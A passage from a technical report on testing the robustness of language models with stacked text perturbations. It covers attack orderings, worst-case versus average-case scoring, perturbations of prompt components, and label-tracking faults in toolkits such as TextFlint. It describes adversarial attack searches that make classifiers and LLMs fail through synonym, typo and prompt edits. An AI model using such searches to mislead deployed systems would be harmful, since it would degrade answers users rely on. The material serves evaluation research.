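In the **transform-then-attack** order, the attack starts from "A CHARMING FILM WITH A GREAT CAST." and searches for further edits. This measures how easily an attacker can break the model on text that is already noisy. The total number of queries is the number Q that the attack makes on the transformed text. However, the attack treats the capitalized review as its original, so its constraints ignore the changes the transformation already made. The tester should therefore also compare the final text with the clean review. Reviews that the model gets wrong before the attack begins should be counted separately,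 as failures of the transformation alone.

**Attacking first and then transforming** gives the final text "A QUAINT FILM WITH A FINE CAST." This order tests whether a successful attack still works after noise is added, and it takes Q + 1 queries, plus one for each further noisy version. Often the attack no longer works, because it stopped as soon as the label flipped, at a probability of 0.46, and a transformation that raises the probability by 0.05 restores the right answer. A change of case is especially likely to undo attacks that depend on exact tokens, because it can move the token boundaries. Accuracy can therefore be higher after both changes than after the attack alone. This doesn't mean that capitals make the model more robust, because the attack selected its text for making the model fail, and the transformation replaced that text with one that hadn't been selected.

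**A transformation can go inside the search** if it edits single words, by joining the pool of candidate edits. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* includes an attack called "checklist", whose pool contains CheckList's contractions and named-entity swaps. The attack searches for any mixture of these edits that makes the model fail. For W words with T substitutes each, a ranked greedy search takes at most 1 + W + WT queries, which is 17 for the film review when T is 3. Adding one typo per word raises this to 21.

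The tester can instead apply a transformation of the whole text, such as the case rule, to every candidate just before querying the model. The search then looks for edits that work despite the capitals. A fixed rule adds no queries, but with a random typo generator the tester would have to average over several draws. Ten draws per candidate would take ten times as many queries.

Of the three, transforming first seems best for estimating the risk from attackers when the inputs are already messy. Searching with the transformation inside is the only one that looks directly for harmful combinations, so it is worth the extra queries for a tester who cares about those.

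### Average case and worst case

Fixed transformations usually support claims about the average case, and attacks support claims about the worst case. Let Vᵢ be the set of perturbed versions of review i that the tester tried. The average-case score is the share of Vᵢ that the model gets right, averaged over all reviews. The worst-case score is the share of reviews for which the model gets every version in Vᵢ right.

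In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) reported average-case and worst-case scores for RoBERTa-base on short film reviews. They generated at least 100 versions of each review at each degree of perturbation. At the lowest degree, with typos in about one character in twenty, the model's score fell from 95.3 percent on clean text to 90.1 percent in the average case and 35.5 percent in the worst.

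Together, these two numbers show that the failures cluster in certain reviews. If every version of every review had an independent 10 percent chance of failure, practically every review would fail at least once in 100 versions, but more than a third never failed.

A worst-case score also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches. Testing more versions can lower the score but never raise it, and an attack that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. In Yoo and colleagues' GloVe experiment, the particle swarm succeeded on 47 percent of reviews and the ranked greedy search on 33 percent, so the greedy search must have missed many failures it could have found.

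Guidance from the model doesn't always make an attack stronger either. Chen and colleagues used the model's confidence scores to pick important words and put typos in them. Each guided typo did more damage on average, lowering the average-case score to 71.7, compared with 90.1 for random typos. But the guided search fooled the model on fewer reviews, with a worst-case score of 66.3, compared with 35.5 for random typos. They suggest that editing only the important words left the search too few options.

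A composed test can support a worst-case claim about one layer and an average-case claim about another. If a tester attacks a review with synonym swaps and then adds random typos, the result is an average over typos for a text chosen as a worst case. Calling this "robustness to typos and synonyms" would hide the difference, so the report should state how each layer was chosen.

### From single attacks to the model

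Chen and colleagues present these measurements as part of an argument that robustness tests should start from the model's capabilities rather than from particular attacks. They say research on attacks and defences had become an arms race, in which each new attack aimed for a higher success rate. A model's accuracy under one attack is little help in deciding whether the model is reliable, because the attack covers one kind of weakness and may succeed through invalid texts. Their toolkit, RobTest, tests eight dimensions of robustness: typos, lookalike characters, phonetic misspellings, synonyms, substitutes that fit the context, inflections, changes of syntax and distracting additions. It scores each one at several degrees of perturbation, in the average and the worst case.

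There is a strong case for reporting average-case scores as well as worst-case scores. With random typos at a degree of 0.3, the worst-case scores fell to 0.4 percent for RoBERTa-base and 0.2 percent for the larger RoBERTa-large, which are too close to separate the two models. The average-case score was higher for the larger model, at 68.9 percent compared with 65.5 percent.

The evidence for using many dimensions is more mixed. Scores varied widely between dimensions, which helps a developer find a model's weak spots. But RoBERTa-large did better than RoBERTa-base on all eight, so any one of them would have ranked the two models correctly. A pair of models whose ranking changed between dimensions would have been a better example.

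The method for combining degrees also has a problem. Let θ₁, …, θₙ be the scores from the highest degree of perturbation to the lowest. The final score starts at V₁ = θ₁ and follows

Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ.

At β = 0.5, the lowest degree of perturbation gets half of the weight and the next lowest a quarter. Chen and colleagues favour low degrees because heavily edited texts are more often invalid, but even at the lowest degree, annotators accepted only 44 percent of the successful synonym attacks as valid. Under their formula, a smaller β gives less weight to heavily perturbed texts, although they say it gives more and therefore suits high-stakes uses. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise RoBERTa-base's final score for random typos in the worst case from 21.4 to about 30.6, so a cautious user who followed their advice would get a more flattering result.

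For this report, the main gap in RobTest is that it measures each dimension separately and leaves all 28 pairs untested. It is a clear improvement on a single attack, but it is incomplete without composed tests.

### Attacks on prompts

The greedy attack above relied on a classifier's probabilities, but many large language models return only text. The tester may also want to perturb the instructions, which often run to several paragraphs. In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the importance of parts of the prompt instead of individual words. They divided prompts into a role ("You are a medical expert"), a directive, additional information, output formatting and examples. They then perturbed one part at a time by inserting special characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, rewriting sentences or removing the whole part.

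They judged success from the output alone. For questions with a fixed answer, an attack succeeded if the response no longer contained that answer. For translations, it succeeded if the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was below 20. GPT-4o judged the attacks on code. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four tasks and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. In the control condition, they perturbed no meaningful part of the prompt.

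| Part perturbed | Four kinds of smaller edit | Whole part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 59.7 to 61.3 | 84.7 |
| Additional information | 54.8 to 56.0 | 61.8 |
| Control | 54.2 to 54.7 | 61.4 |
| Output formatting | 52.8 to 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Examples | 52.7 to 54.4 | 54.8 |
| Role | 51.8 to 53.0 | 53.4 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the directive and the additional information are the most fragile parts of a prompt, but the control results support this only for the directive. More than half of the control prompts already counted as successful attacks, so most of each attack success rate probably reflects tasks that the models fail anyway. Compared with the control, smaller edits to the directive raised the rate by five to seven points, and edits to the additional information raised it by about one. The control rates are higher than those for the role, formatting and examples,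 although the paper's text describes them as the lowest.

The 84.7 percent for removing the directive is also less striking than it looks, because the directive in these prompts contains the question itself, such as the password whose strength the model should assess. Without it, the model has nothing to answer, and the original gold label no longer applies.

A second set of results uses only the 20% of perturbed prompts whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, rose most. Zheng and colleagues introduced this filter partly to keep the prompts plausible, but it selects the least natural ones. It also raised the success rates for the control prompts by six to eight points. The unfiltered rates therefore better reflect the effect of ordinary noise.

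The study doesn't stack edits across parts of the prompt. A greedy search could, but it lacks a score for ranking the edits. In the film review, "quaint" lowered the probability without changing the label, so a search using only labels could not have identified it as progress. Since one prompt usually serves many questions, a tester can use accuracy over a set of questions as the score. With five parts and four kinds of smaller edit, the first round has 20 candidate prompts. If the search edits each part at most once, the next two rounds have 16 and 12. At 100 questions per candidate, a stack of three edits takes 4,800 queries, plus 100 for the original prompt.

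Accuracy on 100 questions has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the search will partly select prompts that did badly by chance. The tester should run the final prompt and the original on fresh questions before reporting the drop in accuracy.

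## What breaks when tools built for different tasks are joined?

A perturbation tool for sentiment analysis can treat a review as plain text with one label. A tool for named-entity recognition, which involves finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as people and places, must track a label for every word. Gui and colleagues describe a tester who wants to reverse a text's sentiment and change the names in it, and who must first make separate tools compatible. If the tester gets this wrong, the perturbed text may look fine but have gold labels attached to the wrong words, so a model's correct answers count as failures.

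### A name swap followed by a typo

Many datasets store each name's location as a pair of character positions. In "Ana flew from Rome to Lima.", "Rome" occupies positions 14–18, counting from zero and excluding the end position. Suppose an entity swap replaces "Rome" with "Buenos Aires", and a typo rule then drops the "e" from "Buenos".

| Step | Text | Correct positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ana flew from Rome to Lima. | Ana 0–3, Rome 14–18, Lima 22–26 |
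| After the swap | Ana flew from Buenos Aires to Lima. | Ana 0–3, Buenos Aires 14–26, Lima 30–34 |
| After the typo | Ana flew from Bunos Aires to Lima. | Ana 0–3, Bunos Aires 14–25, Lima 29–33 |

If the swap changes only the text and the tester keeps the old positions, 14–18 covers "Buen" and 22–26 covers "ires". A model that finds all three names would get credit only for "Ana".

The correction is simple arithmetic for small edits. If an edit replaces the characters from a to b with m new ones, the text grows by

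δ = m − (b − a).

Names that start at b or later move by δ, and names that end at a or earlier stay where they are. If the edit falls inside a name, only the name's end moves. The swap has δ = 12 − 4 = 8 and the typo has δ = −1, so "Lima" moves from 22 to 30 and then to 29. The typo's position refers to the text after the swap, so the tester must apply the shifts in the same order as the edits. Shifting positions doesn't work for a paraphrase that turns "from Rome to Lima" into "to Lima from Rome", so a person or program has to find the names again.

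Other datasets store one label per token, which here means a word or punctuation mark. In the common BIO scheme, B marks the beginning of a name, I marks its continuation, and O marks everything outside names. The original sentence has seven tokens and seven labels, but the swap adds an eighth token.

| Token | Ana | flew | from | Buenos | Aires | to | Lima | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
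| Old labels | B-PER | O | O | B-LOC | O | B-LOC | O | none |
| Correct labels | B-PER | O | O | B-LOC | I-LOC | O | B-LOC | O |

With the old list, "to" is a place and "Lima" isn't.

Comparing the number of tokens with the number of labels would catch this error, but a second edit can hide it. If a typo rule removes the space between "flew" and "from" after the swap, "Ana flewfrom Buenos Aires to Lima." has seven tokens again. The old list of labels is then the right length, but it marks "Aires" as a complete place name and leaves out "Buenos".

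The missing "e" in "Bunos" causes no such trouble, because the misspelled name still refers to a city. But the typo is in the name that the swap just inserted. If the model misses "Bunos Aires", the tester needs to try each change alone, using "Buenos Aires" and a misspelled "Rome".

### Answers, sentence pairs and free text

In question answering, the gold label is often a position in a passage. For example, the answer to "When did the bridge open?" starts at character 21 of the passage "The bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 1988." If the tester inserts "officially" before "opened", the answer moves to character 32, and the old position covers a space and the letters "ope". Searching the new passage for "1932" fixes this only if the number occurs once. If another perturbation has put "The tunnel opened in 1932." at the start, the search finds the tunnel's date.

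A typo can do more damage when it changes the answer itself. Swapping the last two digits of "1932" makes the passage support "1923" instead. A language model that writes out its answer avoids the problem of positions, but a changed answer still affects it. TextFlint's class for question answering handles both problems by converting character positions to word positions and marking the answer's words as protected.

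In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Either text can be edited, and adding the same adverb to the premise has a different effect from adding it to the hypothesis.

| Sentence edited | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A woman plays the violin. | A woman plays an instrument. | Entailment |
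| Premise | A woman loudly plays the violin. | A woman plays an instrument. | Entailment |
| Hypothesis | A woman plays the violin. | A woman loudly plays an instrument. | Neutral |
| Both | A woman loudly plays the violin. | A woman loudly plays an instrument. | Entailment |

Gui and colleagues consider their adverb-insertion rule suitable for most language tasks, but in natural language inference, a tester who applied it only to the hypothesis would get wrong labels. Their example of an adversarial attack on this task changes only the premise, from "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". The hypothesis is that all the rooms have balconies, and the model's answer changes from contradiction to neutral. This isn't a convincing failure, because neither premise strictly rules out the hypothesis.

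Translation and summarization have a reference text that shows one good answer, not a fixed label. Suppose the reference for the sentence about Ana is the German "Ana flog von Rom nach Lima." After the entity swap, a good translation contains "Buenos Aires" instead of "Rom", so the tool must find "Rom" in the reference and replace it. After the typo, the reference should stay the same, because a good translator would ignore the misspelling. A tool that stacks the two edits therefore needs a separate rule for each perturbation, so that it copies the swap into the reference but not the typo.

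### The same edit can suit one task and ruin another

Replacing "great" with "terrible" reverses the sentiment of a review, but both words are adjectives. A part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, should therefore give the same tags as before. Gui and colleagues list antonym swaps as suitable for part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition and dependency parsing, which maps the grammatical links between words. They allow another rule only for part-of-speech tagging. It turns "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". The new sentence doesn't make much sense, but "imponderable" is clearly a noun there.

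Inserting a negation, as when "John lives in Ireland" becomes "John doesn't live in Ireland", is grouped with antonym swaps. The insertion works for finding names, but it takes more care for part-of-speech tagging, because "live" is a different verb form from "lives" and the added words need their own tags.

| Task | What the gold label describes | Antonym swap | Name swap | Typo inside a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
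| Part-of-speech tagging | Each word's grammatical role | Tags stay | Tags stay, extra words need new ones | Tags usually stay |
| Named-entity recognition | The names and their types | Names stay, positions may shift | Positions need updating | Positions may shift |
| Sentiment analysis | The opinion in the text | Label may reverse | Label usually stays | Label usually stays |
| Question answering | An answer from the passage | Answer may change | Answer changes if it is the name | Answer may change if the typo hits it |
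| Translation | A reference text | Reference must change | Reference must change | Reference stays |

A stack is safe for a task only if the tester knows how every step affects that task's label. Joining two tools can therefore produce far fewer usable combinations than their catalogues suggest.

### How TextFlint keeps text and labels together

TextFlint turns every example into a Sample object, which stores the example's parts in separate fields. A sample for named-entity recognition has fields for the words and the tags, and a list of the names with their positions. Transformations edit the sample through a small set of operations, and TextFlint's documentation lists replacing, inserting, deleting and swapping items. Each task has its own Sample class, which determines what these operations do to the labels.

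In TextFlint's code for named entities, deleting a word also deletes its tag, and an inserted word gets the tag O. Swapping a name rebuilds the words, the tags and the list of positions together. If a sentence contains several names, TextFlint replaces the last one first, so that a longer substitute for "Lima" doesn't shift the position of "Rome" before "Rome" is replaced. The code also raises an error when it loads or saves a sample with unequal numbers of words and tags. These steps handle the example of Ana's flight correctly.

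Other sequences can fail because the insert and delete operations update the words and tags but not the list of positions. Suppose an insertion changes the sentence to "Ana quickly flew from Rome to Lima." The list still marks words 3 and 5 (counting from zero) as places, but these are now "from" and "to". Unless another part of the toolkit refreshes the list, a later entity swap would replace those two words with place names and leave "Rome" and "Lima" in the sentence. The check would still pass because there would be as many tags as words. A tester can avoid this by swapping names before inserting words, or by saving and reloading the data in between, since loading rebuilds the list.

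A separate fault affects data in the BIOES scheme, which extends BIO with tags for the last word of a name and for one-word names. The entity swap writes these tags correctly but then reads them with the function for BIO, which raises an error.

TextFlint also marks each word as original, protected for the task, or modified. Its text class marks replaced and inserted words as modified, and its word-level transformations skip every word not marked original. In the film review from earlier, a typo rule that ran after the synonym swap would therefore leave "movie" alone. Like TextAttack's rule against editing a word twice, this makes failures easier to trace but rules out combined edits such as "movei".

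The entity swap doesn't follow this policy. It builds the new text without any marks, because the lines that would mark the new name are commented out. It also erases the marks from earlier edits. A later typo can therefore change "Buenos Aires", and probably will. At its default settings, TextFlint's general typo rule edits two words in a text of eight tokens. Excluding stopwords and punctuation leaves five words to choose from, and if each is equally likely, the chance that at least one of the two belongs to the new name is 1 − 3/10, or 70 percent. There are good reasons either to allow or to forbid double edits, but a study should apply the same policy to every pair of transformations.

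In TextFlint, an edit that replaces the whole text marks every word as modified, so the documentation advises against it. A word-level transformation that runs next would have no words left to edit and would return nothing. The generator drops any example for which a transformation returns nothing, so the scores for two transformations may come from different sets of examples.

Separate modules handle transformations, adversarial attacks and subpopulations, which are subsets of the data chosen by some property, such as the shortest fifth of the texts. A user can stack two transformations by putting them in a nested list in the configuration file. Gui and colleagues give the example of a pipeline that inserts adverbs and swaps names. But the generator passes the original dataset to each module, so a user who lists a typo rule and an attack in the same file gets one set of texts with typos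 and another set of attacked texts, but no texts with both. To attack the misspelled texts, the user has to save them and start a second run.

TextFlint also doesn't reliably block invalid transformations. It has a list of allowed transformations for each task, but uses the list only if the user doesn't name any transformations. If the user does, the generator accepts any that belong to the task or to the general-purpose group, which includes the antonym swap. A user who names the antonym swap for sentiment analysis gets no error, and a positive example that becomes "A terrible film" can keep the label "positive".

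### Robustness Gym and NL-Augmenter

TextFlint's labels follow the edits because one team wrote all the transformations around the same object. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, tried to combine existing tools. They observed that each tool supports only some kinds of evaluation and that testers who adopt one tend to stay with those kinds, a problem they call "idiomatic lock-in". Their toolkit offers four kinds of evaluation through one interface: subpopulations, transformations, adversarial attacks and ready-made evaluation sets. Each produces a "slice", a collection of examples. Wrappers let the user call TextAttack for attacks and nlpaug for transformations.

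The toolkit first computes information about each example, such as a grammatical analysis, and stores it with the text. Functions called slice builders then use the text and the stored information to select or perturb examples. The toolkit also records each slice's source dataset and the sequence of builders that produced it, which is useful for reporting composed tests.

A user can combine a subpopulation with a transformation, but the order matters here too. One built-in filter selects examples that contain given words, such as "she" and "her". If it runs after a typo rule, it misses every text in which "she" has become "hse", so it is better to select first and perturb afterwards. Stored information also describes only the text from which the toolkit computed it. After an entity swap, a stored list of name positions is out of date and the tester has to compute it again.

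A common interface also makes scores look more comparable than they are. A sample report on BERT, an older model, lists its accuracy on sentence pairs from a natural language inference dataset.

| Slice | Pairs | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 9,840 | 90.9 |
| Keyboard errors | 9,140 | 65.8 |
| Adversarial attack | 2,920 | 80.3 |

The attack seems to do less harm than ordinary typos, but its slice is missing about 6,900 pairs. Depending on how the model would have done on those, its accuracy on the full set could be from 24 to 94 percent. For keyboard errors, the range is only 61 to 68 percent. Anyone who compares a single perturbation with a stack should therefore use only the examples that both slices contain.

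NL-Augmenter, a collection of transformations contributed by many researchers in 2021, assigns each operation a type based on its task. Tran, comparing such tools, calls its transformations "task-sensitive". Using these types, software can block a sentence with labelled words from being passed to an operation that returns only text, which would have prevented the mistake with "Buen" and "ires". But matching types don't guarantee that two operations are valid together. A synonym swap and a typo rule might both have the type "sentiment analysis" and still turn "informal" into "causal", as in the earlier example.

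### One perturbation per call

Tran's perturber leaves stacking perturbations to the user and has no samples, tags or marks. Each call takes a text, the name of a perturbation, its parameters and a random seed, and returns a text. The service stores nothing between calls.

The user also has to keep the labels correct. In a preview of a robustness study, Tran perturbed only the question in multiple-choice science problems and left the answer choices and the gold answer byte-identical. A plain text tool suits this setup because the gold answer is one of the choices and doesn't depend on positions in the question. In the example of Ana's flight, the user would have to work out the labels' new positions by comparing the text before and after each call.

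The catalogue flags each perturbation as in or out of scope, depending on whether it is a natural change that preserves meaning. This helps with selection, but one flag can't cover every task. Replacing "their" with "there" is in scope, and most readers would still understand the sentence. But when the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the same edit can change the right answer.

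In return for giving up labels, perturber offers strong guarantees about the text. It resets the random generators before each call, so that the same text, perturbation, parameters and seed give the same output. Tran repeated each of 63 deterministic perturbations 20 times across five seeds and found no differences. He excluded another 16, which use a language model. (The two numbers add up to more than the 68 perturbations in the public catalogue, presumably because they include ten wrapped from Brittlebench and one that IBM withheld over a licence.)

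He also compared the output of the Python library with that of the web service, and all 378 comparisons matched byte for byte. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both call the same function, and 378 is 63 times six, which suggests six short test inputs. It is still the right thing to check, because if every step gives identical output for every text, every chain of steps does too, and a team that uses the library can reproduce the work of a team that used the service. The check doesn't cover different versions of the software, so a report should also give the version number.

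### What each design can guarantee

| | Framework with task labels | Plain text-to-text layer |
|---|---|---|
| Names, answers and tags | Can update them with every edit | The user must update them |
| Invalid edits for the task | Can block them, if its rules are right | Returns the text anyway |
| Protected words | Can mark them | The user passes in only the text that may change |
| New tasks | Someone must write a new sample class | Works at once on any text |
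| Repeating one edit | May need the whole dataset and configuration | Needs the text, parameters, seed and version |

Some perturbations also require task-specific knowledge. One of TextFlint's transformations changes "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries." to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries.", which reverses the opinion of the burgers but not of the fries. The transformation relies on the fact that the label refers to the burgers, and a plain text layer has no access to that information.

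However, the gaps in TextFlint's code show that a framework's guarantees hold only if every operation updates every field. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of transformations, and a fault such as the outdated position list appears only when two particular kinds of edit are combined. Users may also trust a framework more than their own scripts and check its output less.

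The plain layer seems better for testing large language models when the gold label is a short answer, as long as the tester passes in only the part of the prompt that may change. Tasks with labels inside the text need a framework, or at least a text layer that reports each edit's position and length along with the new text. The rule for δ could then update the labels after every step without the text layer having to interpret them.

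### Why the same settings can give different texts

Programs split text into words differently. TextFlint's tokenizer separates "n't" from the verb, so "He isn't from Rome" has five tokens, while a dataset that splits text at spaces has four labels for it. If the user loads the sentence as plain text with those labels, the length check raises an error. Supplying a ready-made list of words avoids this, but the next tool in a chain may split the text differently, and the model under test has its own tokenizer too.

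Splitting a text and joining it again can also undo an earlier perturbation. According to TextFlint's documentation, this may not restore the original punctuation and spacing, and it doesn't preserve line breaks. One of perturber's perturbations breaks lines at a fixed width, as in text pasted from an email. If a tester applies it and then uses TextFlint to add typos, the line breaks may disappear. The model would then be tested only on the typos, even though the configuration lists both perturbations as active.

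Random choices also cause differences. TextFlint sets its random seed at the start of each pass over a dataset, so every choice depends on how many came before it. Adding one review at the top of the file, or one transformation at the start of the list, can change the typos in all later texts. The entity swap also depends on earlier examples because it removes each name it replaces from its list of substitutes, to avoid swapping the name for itself, and never puts it back. Once "Rome" has appeared in one sentence, the swap can't use it as a substitute in any later one.

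Resetting the seed for every call, as perturber does, removes these dependencies. But because the default seed is always zero, two typo rules in a chain may draw the same random numbers and tend to edit the same places. The tester can avoid this by using and recording a different seed for each text and each step.

Fixing a seed does not make a language model's rewrites reproducible. Perturber's 16 model-backed perturbations include paraphrasing, changes of register and translation into another language and back, and Tran does not guarantee that they will give the same output twice. When perturbations are stacked, the output of later steps can therefore vary too, even if those steps have fixed seeds. Testers can avoid this by saving the rewritten text and starting the later steps from the saved copy.

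Programs can use the same name for different rules, even simple ones. Tran argues that researchers keep rewriting the perturbations they need for robustness studies, so "typos" in one paper may not mean the same edit as "typos" in another. TextFlint alone has two typo rules. The general rule skips stopwords and never changes the first or last letter of a word. The rule for named entities edits only names and may change the last letter, so it can turn "Lima" into "Limo", which the general rule can't. If one team applies the general rule after an entity swap and another applies the rule for names, both can report "entity swap plus typos", but the second team misspells the swapped names every time.

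Tran addresses this with a shared catalogue that has one definition for each perturbation. For the ten perturbations taken from Brittlebench, perturber has both its own version and a wrapper around the original code, so a user can compare the outputs byte for byte at a given seed. This is a much stronger check than comparing descriptions, but it works only if a study has released its code and that code still runs. Publishing the perturbed texts is simpler and also works for paraphrases. Gui and colleagues published 6,903 transformed datasets, which other researchers can use without running TextFlint.

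## Does a text still mean the same after several perturbations?

Two teams can apply the same stack of perturbations, get identical texts and still disagree about whether the test is fair. It is fair only if the expected answers are right for the perturbed texts. Many studies call their perturbations "semantics-preserving", but they use at least three different standards for that term.

### Same answer, same meaning, natural text

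The most lenient standard is that the gold answer stays the same. Romanou and colleagues use it for Brittlebench, and also require that the perturbed question still contain the information needed to answer it.

A stricter standard requires the whole meaning to stay the same. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested language models on reworded medical exam questions. They rejected any rewording that changed a symptom, a dose or the severity of a disease, even if the change didn't affect the answer.

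The third standard is that the text reads naturally. Gui and colleagues argue that a robustness result is credible only if the transformed texts "conform to human language", so they had people rate TextFlint's transformations for plausibility and grammaticality.

A text can pass the first standard and fail the other two. You and Lowd (2022), in *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of a positive film review that mentions "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink". An attack replaced "Blue" with "disconsolate", which is a synonym only when "blue" means sad. The review is still clearly positive, so its gold label is still right, but "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon" no longer names the beer and reads unnaturally.

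Other combinations are possible too, as these versions of "A charming film with a great cast." show.

| Text | Same label | Same meaning | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charming movie with a great cast. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A charming play with a great cast. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A charming film with great a cast. | Yes | Yes | No |
| A tedious film with a dull cast. | No | No | Yes |

The first column applies to sentiment analysis. In other tasks, an edit can change the correct answer even if it keeps the meaning, as a typo does when the task is to spot spelling mistakes.

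Some studies combine the standards in one score. You and Lowd rate "grammar" from 1 to 5, but their definition also requires a similar meaning. Chen and colleagues call a text valid if it keeps the label and the meaning of the parts that determine the label, and they reject texts that are hard to understand. A low score on either measure doesn't show which standard the text failed.

### How label errors accumulate

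Suppose each perturbation keeps the label valid with probability v, and the steps are independent. After n steps, the share of texts with a valid label is vⁿ.

| Steps | 99% valid per step | 95% valid per step | 90% valid per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |

If each perturbation leaves 95 percent of the labels valid, about 77 percent are still valid after five. If the right answer has changed for the other 23 percent, a perfect model would give the new answers and score only 77 percent against the original labels. A tester who didn't check the texts would wrongly report a 23-point loss. To keep 95 percent of the labels valid after five perturbations, each one has to leave about 99 percent valid.

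Real steps are rarely independent, so the share of texts that remain valid can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. It can be higher because the same texts may be fragile at every step. Five steps leave 95 percent of texts valid if each would spoil the same 5 percent, but only 75 percent if each would spoil a different 5 percent. The 77 percent predicted for independent steps is close to the bottom of this range.

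The share can fall below 75 percent only if some steps do more damage to perturbed text than to clean text. This can happen because readers use spelling and context to recover a damaged word, and a stack of perturbations can damage both. A typo in a rare synonym is one example. Suppose a synonym rule changes "a charming film" to "a fetching film", and a typo rule then replaces the "f" with the neighbouring "r" on the keyboard. The result is "a retching film", which sounds like an insult. A similar typo in the original would have given "vharming", which most readers would understand at once.

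Later steps can also do less harm than they would alone. A synonym rule that skips a misspelled word can't introduce an error there. A language model that paraphrases the text may correct earlier typos. But it may also paraphrase "retching" literally, as in "a nauseating film", and then no reader could work out what the original said.

### What human raters found

The best evidence on how perturbations accumulate comes from Chen and colleagues, although they never combined different perturbations. They had three trained annotators judge successful attacks at five degrees of perturbation, with 50 texts for each combination of edit type and degree. The annotators saw the original text, its label and the perturbed version, and decided by majority vote whether the perturbed version was valid.

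Their results allow a rough test of independence. The table counts each 5 percent of the text as one step and uses the acceptance rate at 5 percent to predict the other rates. Degrees are shares of characters for typos and of words for synonyms.

| Share of text edited | Typos accepted | Predicted if independent | Synonyms accepted | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | (starting value) | 44% | (starting value) |
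| 10% | 94% | 92% | 32% | 19% |
| 30% | 26% | 78% | 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% | 66% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 2% | 52% | 14% | under 0.1% |

Several perturbations together can do more or less harm than they would if each acted independently. Typos do little harm at first and then much more than predicted, probably because readers can fill gaps only while enough of the text is intact. Synonym swaps change the meaning of more than half of the texts at the lowest degree, but some texts keep their meaning after almost any number of further swaps, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in the same fragile texts.

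With 50 texts per cell, these rates could easily be off by several points, but sampling error is too small to explain gaps this large. A bigger concern is that the annotators saw only attacks that had fooled the model, so they probably saw more invalid texts than a random sample would contain. A swap that reverses the opinion in a review should change the model's answer, and the attack then counts as a success.

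The results also depend on whether the typo rate is a share of words or of characters, and a report could describe either as "typos at 0.3". When Chen and colleagues put typos in 30 percent of the words, with only one typo allowed per word, the annotators accepted every text. When they edited 30 percent of the characters, which is nearly two typos per word, the annotators accepted 26 percent of the texts.

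Other studies also found that many texts produced by automatic attacks were invalid. In a separate evaluation of three attack methods, Chen and colleagues' annotators accepted 25.5 percent of texts from an attack that uses context to choose words, 20.0 percent from a synonym attack and 31.5 percent from a typo attack. The 2021 study behind Adversarial GLUE, a benchmark of attacked texts, found that 90 percent of automated attacks changed the meaning or confused human annotators, according to You and Lowd. They give the example of a negative review in which an attack replaced "bad" with "good". The model changed its answer to positive, which was probably correct for the altered review.

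You and Lowd also tried having people choose or write the substitutions with help from the attack's search. In the Pabst review, a person replaced "Blue Ribbon" with "cheap", which also fooled the classifier and at least produced a readable sentence. Across 532 examples, texts made with human help scored higher than fully automatic ones, on average, for grammar and plausibility. This is weak evidence because the two researchers wrote and rated the examples themselves.

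Human and model judges have checked many perturbed texts, but mostly with one kind of change in each.

| Study | Who judged | Standard | What each text contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Three annotators | Label, relevant meaning and readability | One kind of edit, often many times |
| Gui and colleagues | Human raters | Plausibility and grammaticality | One transformation |
| You and Lowd | The researchers | Grammar (including meaning) and plausibility | One or more word changes |
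| Romanou and colleagues | Three experts and a model | Same gold answer | One kind of word-level edit |
| Alkaeed and colleagues | One clinician and two models | Exact clinical meaning | One kind of rewording |
| Tran | A model | Same meaning | One perturbation |

None of these studies was designed to rate compositions of different perturbations. TextFlint's human ratings are for individual transformations, so a tester who combines two well-rated ones can't assume that people would rate the result well.

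### Brittlebench's 99.8 percent and perturber's 67 percent

Two validation results from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8 percent of the cases they judged kept all crucial information. Tran reports an average same-meaning rate of only 0.67 for perturbations listed in his catalogue as natural and meaning-preserving.

Brittlebench used GPT-5 to check whether questions kept their meaning after the four kinds of edit most likely to damage them: typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words. GPT-5 compared 100 pairs of original and perturbed questions for each kind of edit on each of six benchmarks. It found that the perturbation had changed or removed crucial information in only five of the 2,400 pairs. The edits in those five pairs affected words and symbols that carried the logic of the question. For example, splitting "greater than" can break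 a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities unclear.

Three experts also labelled 35 pairs for each kind of edit and benchmark, or 840 in total. Romanou and colleagues report how often the experts agreed, but not how many pairs they rejected. The experts may have rejected far more pairs than the judge did. They disagreed with the judge on 6 percent of pairs, and if the judge approved nearly all 840, as it did in the full sample, then the experts rejected the pair in almost every disagreement. Their rejection rate would be about 6 percent, roughly 30 times the judge's.

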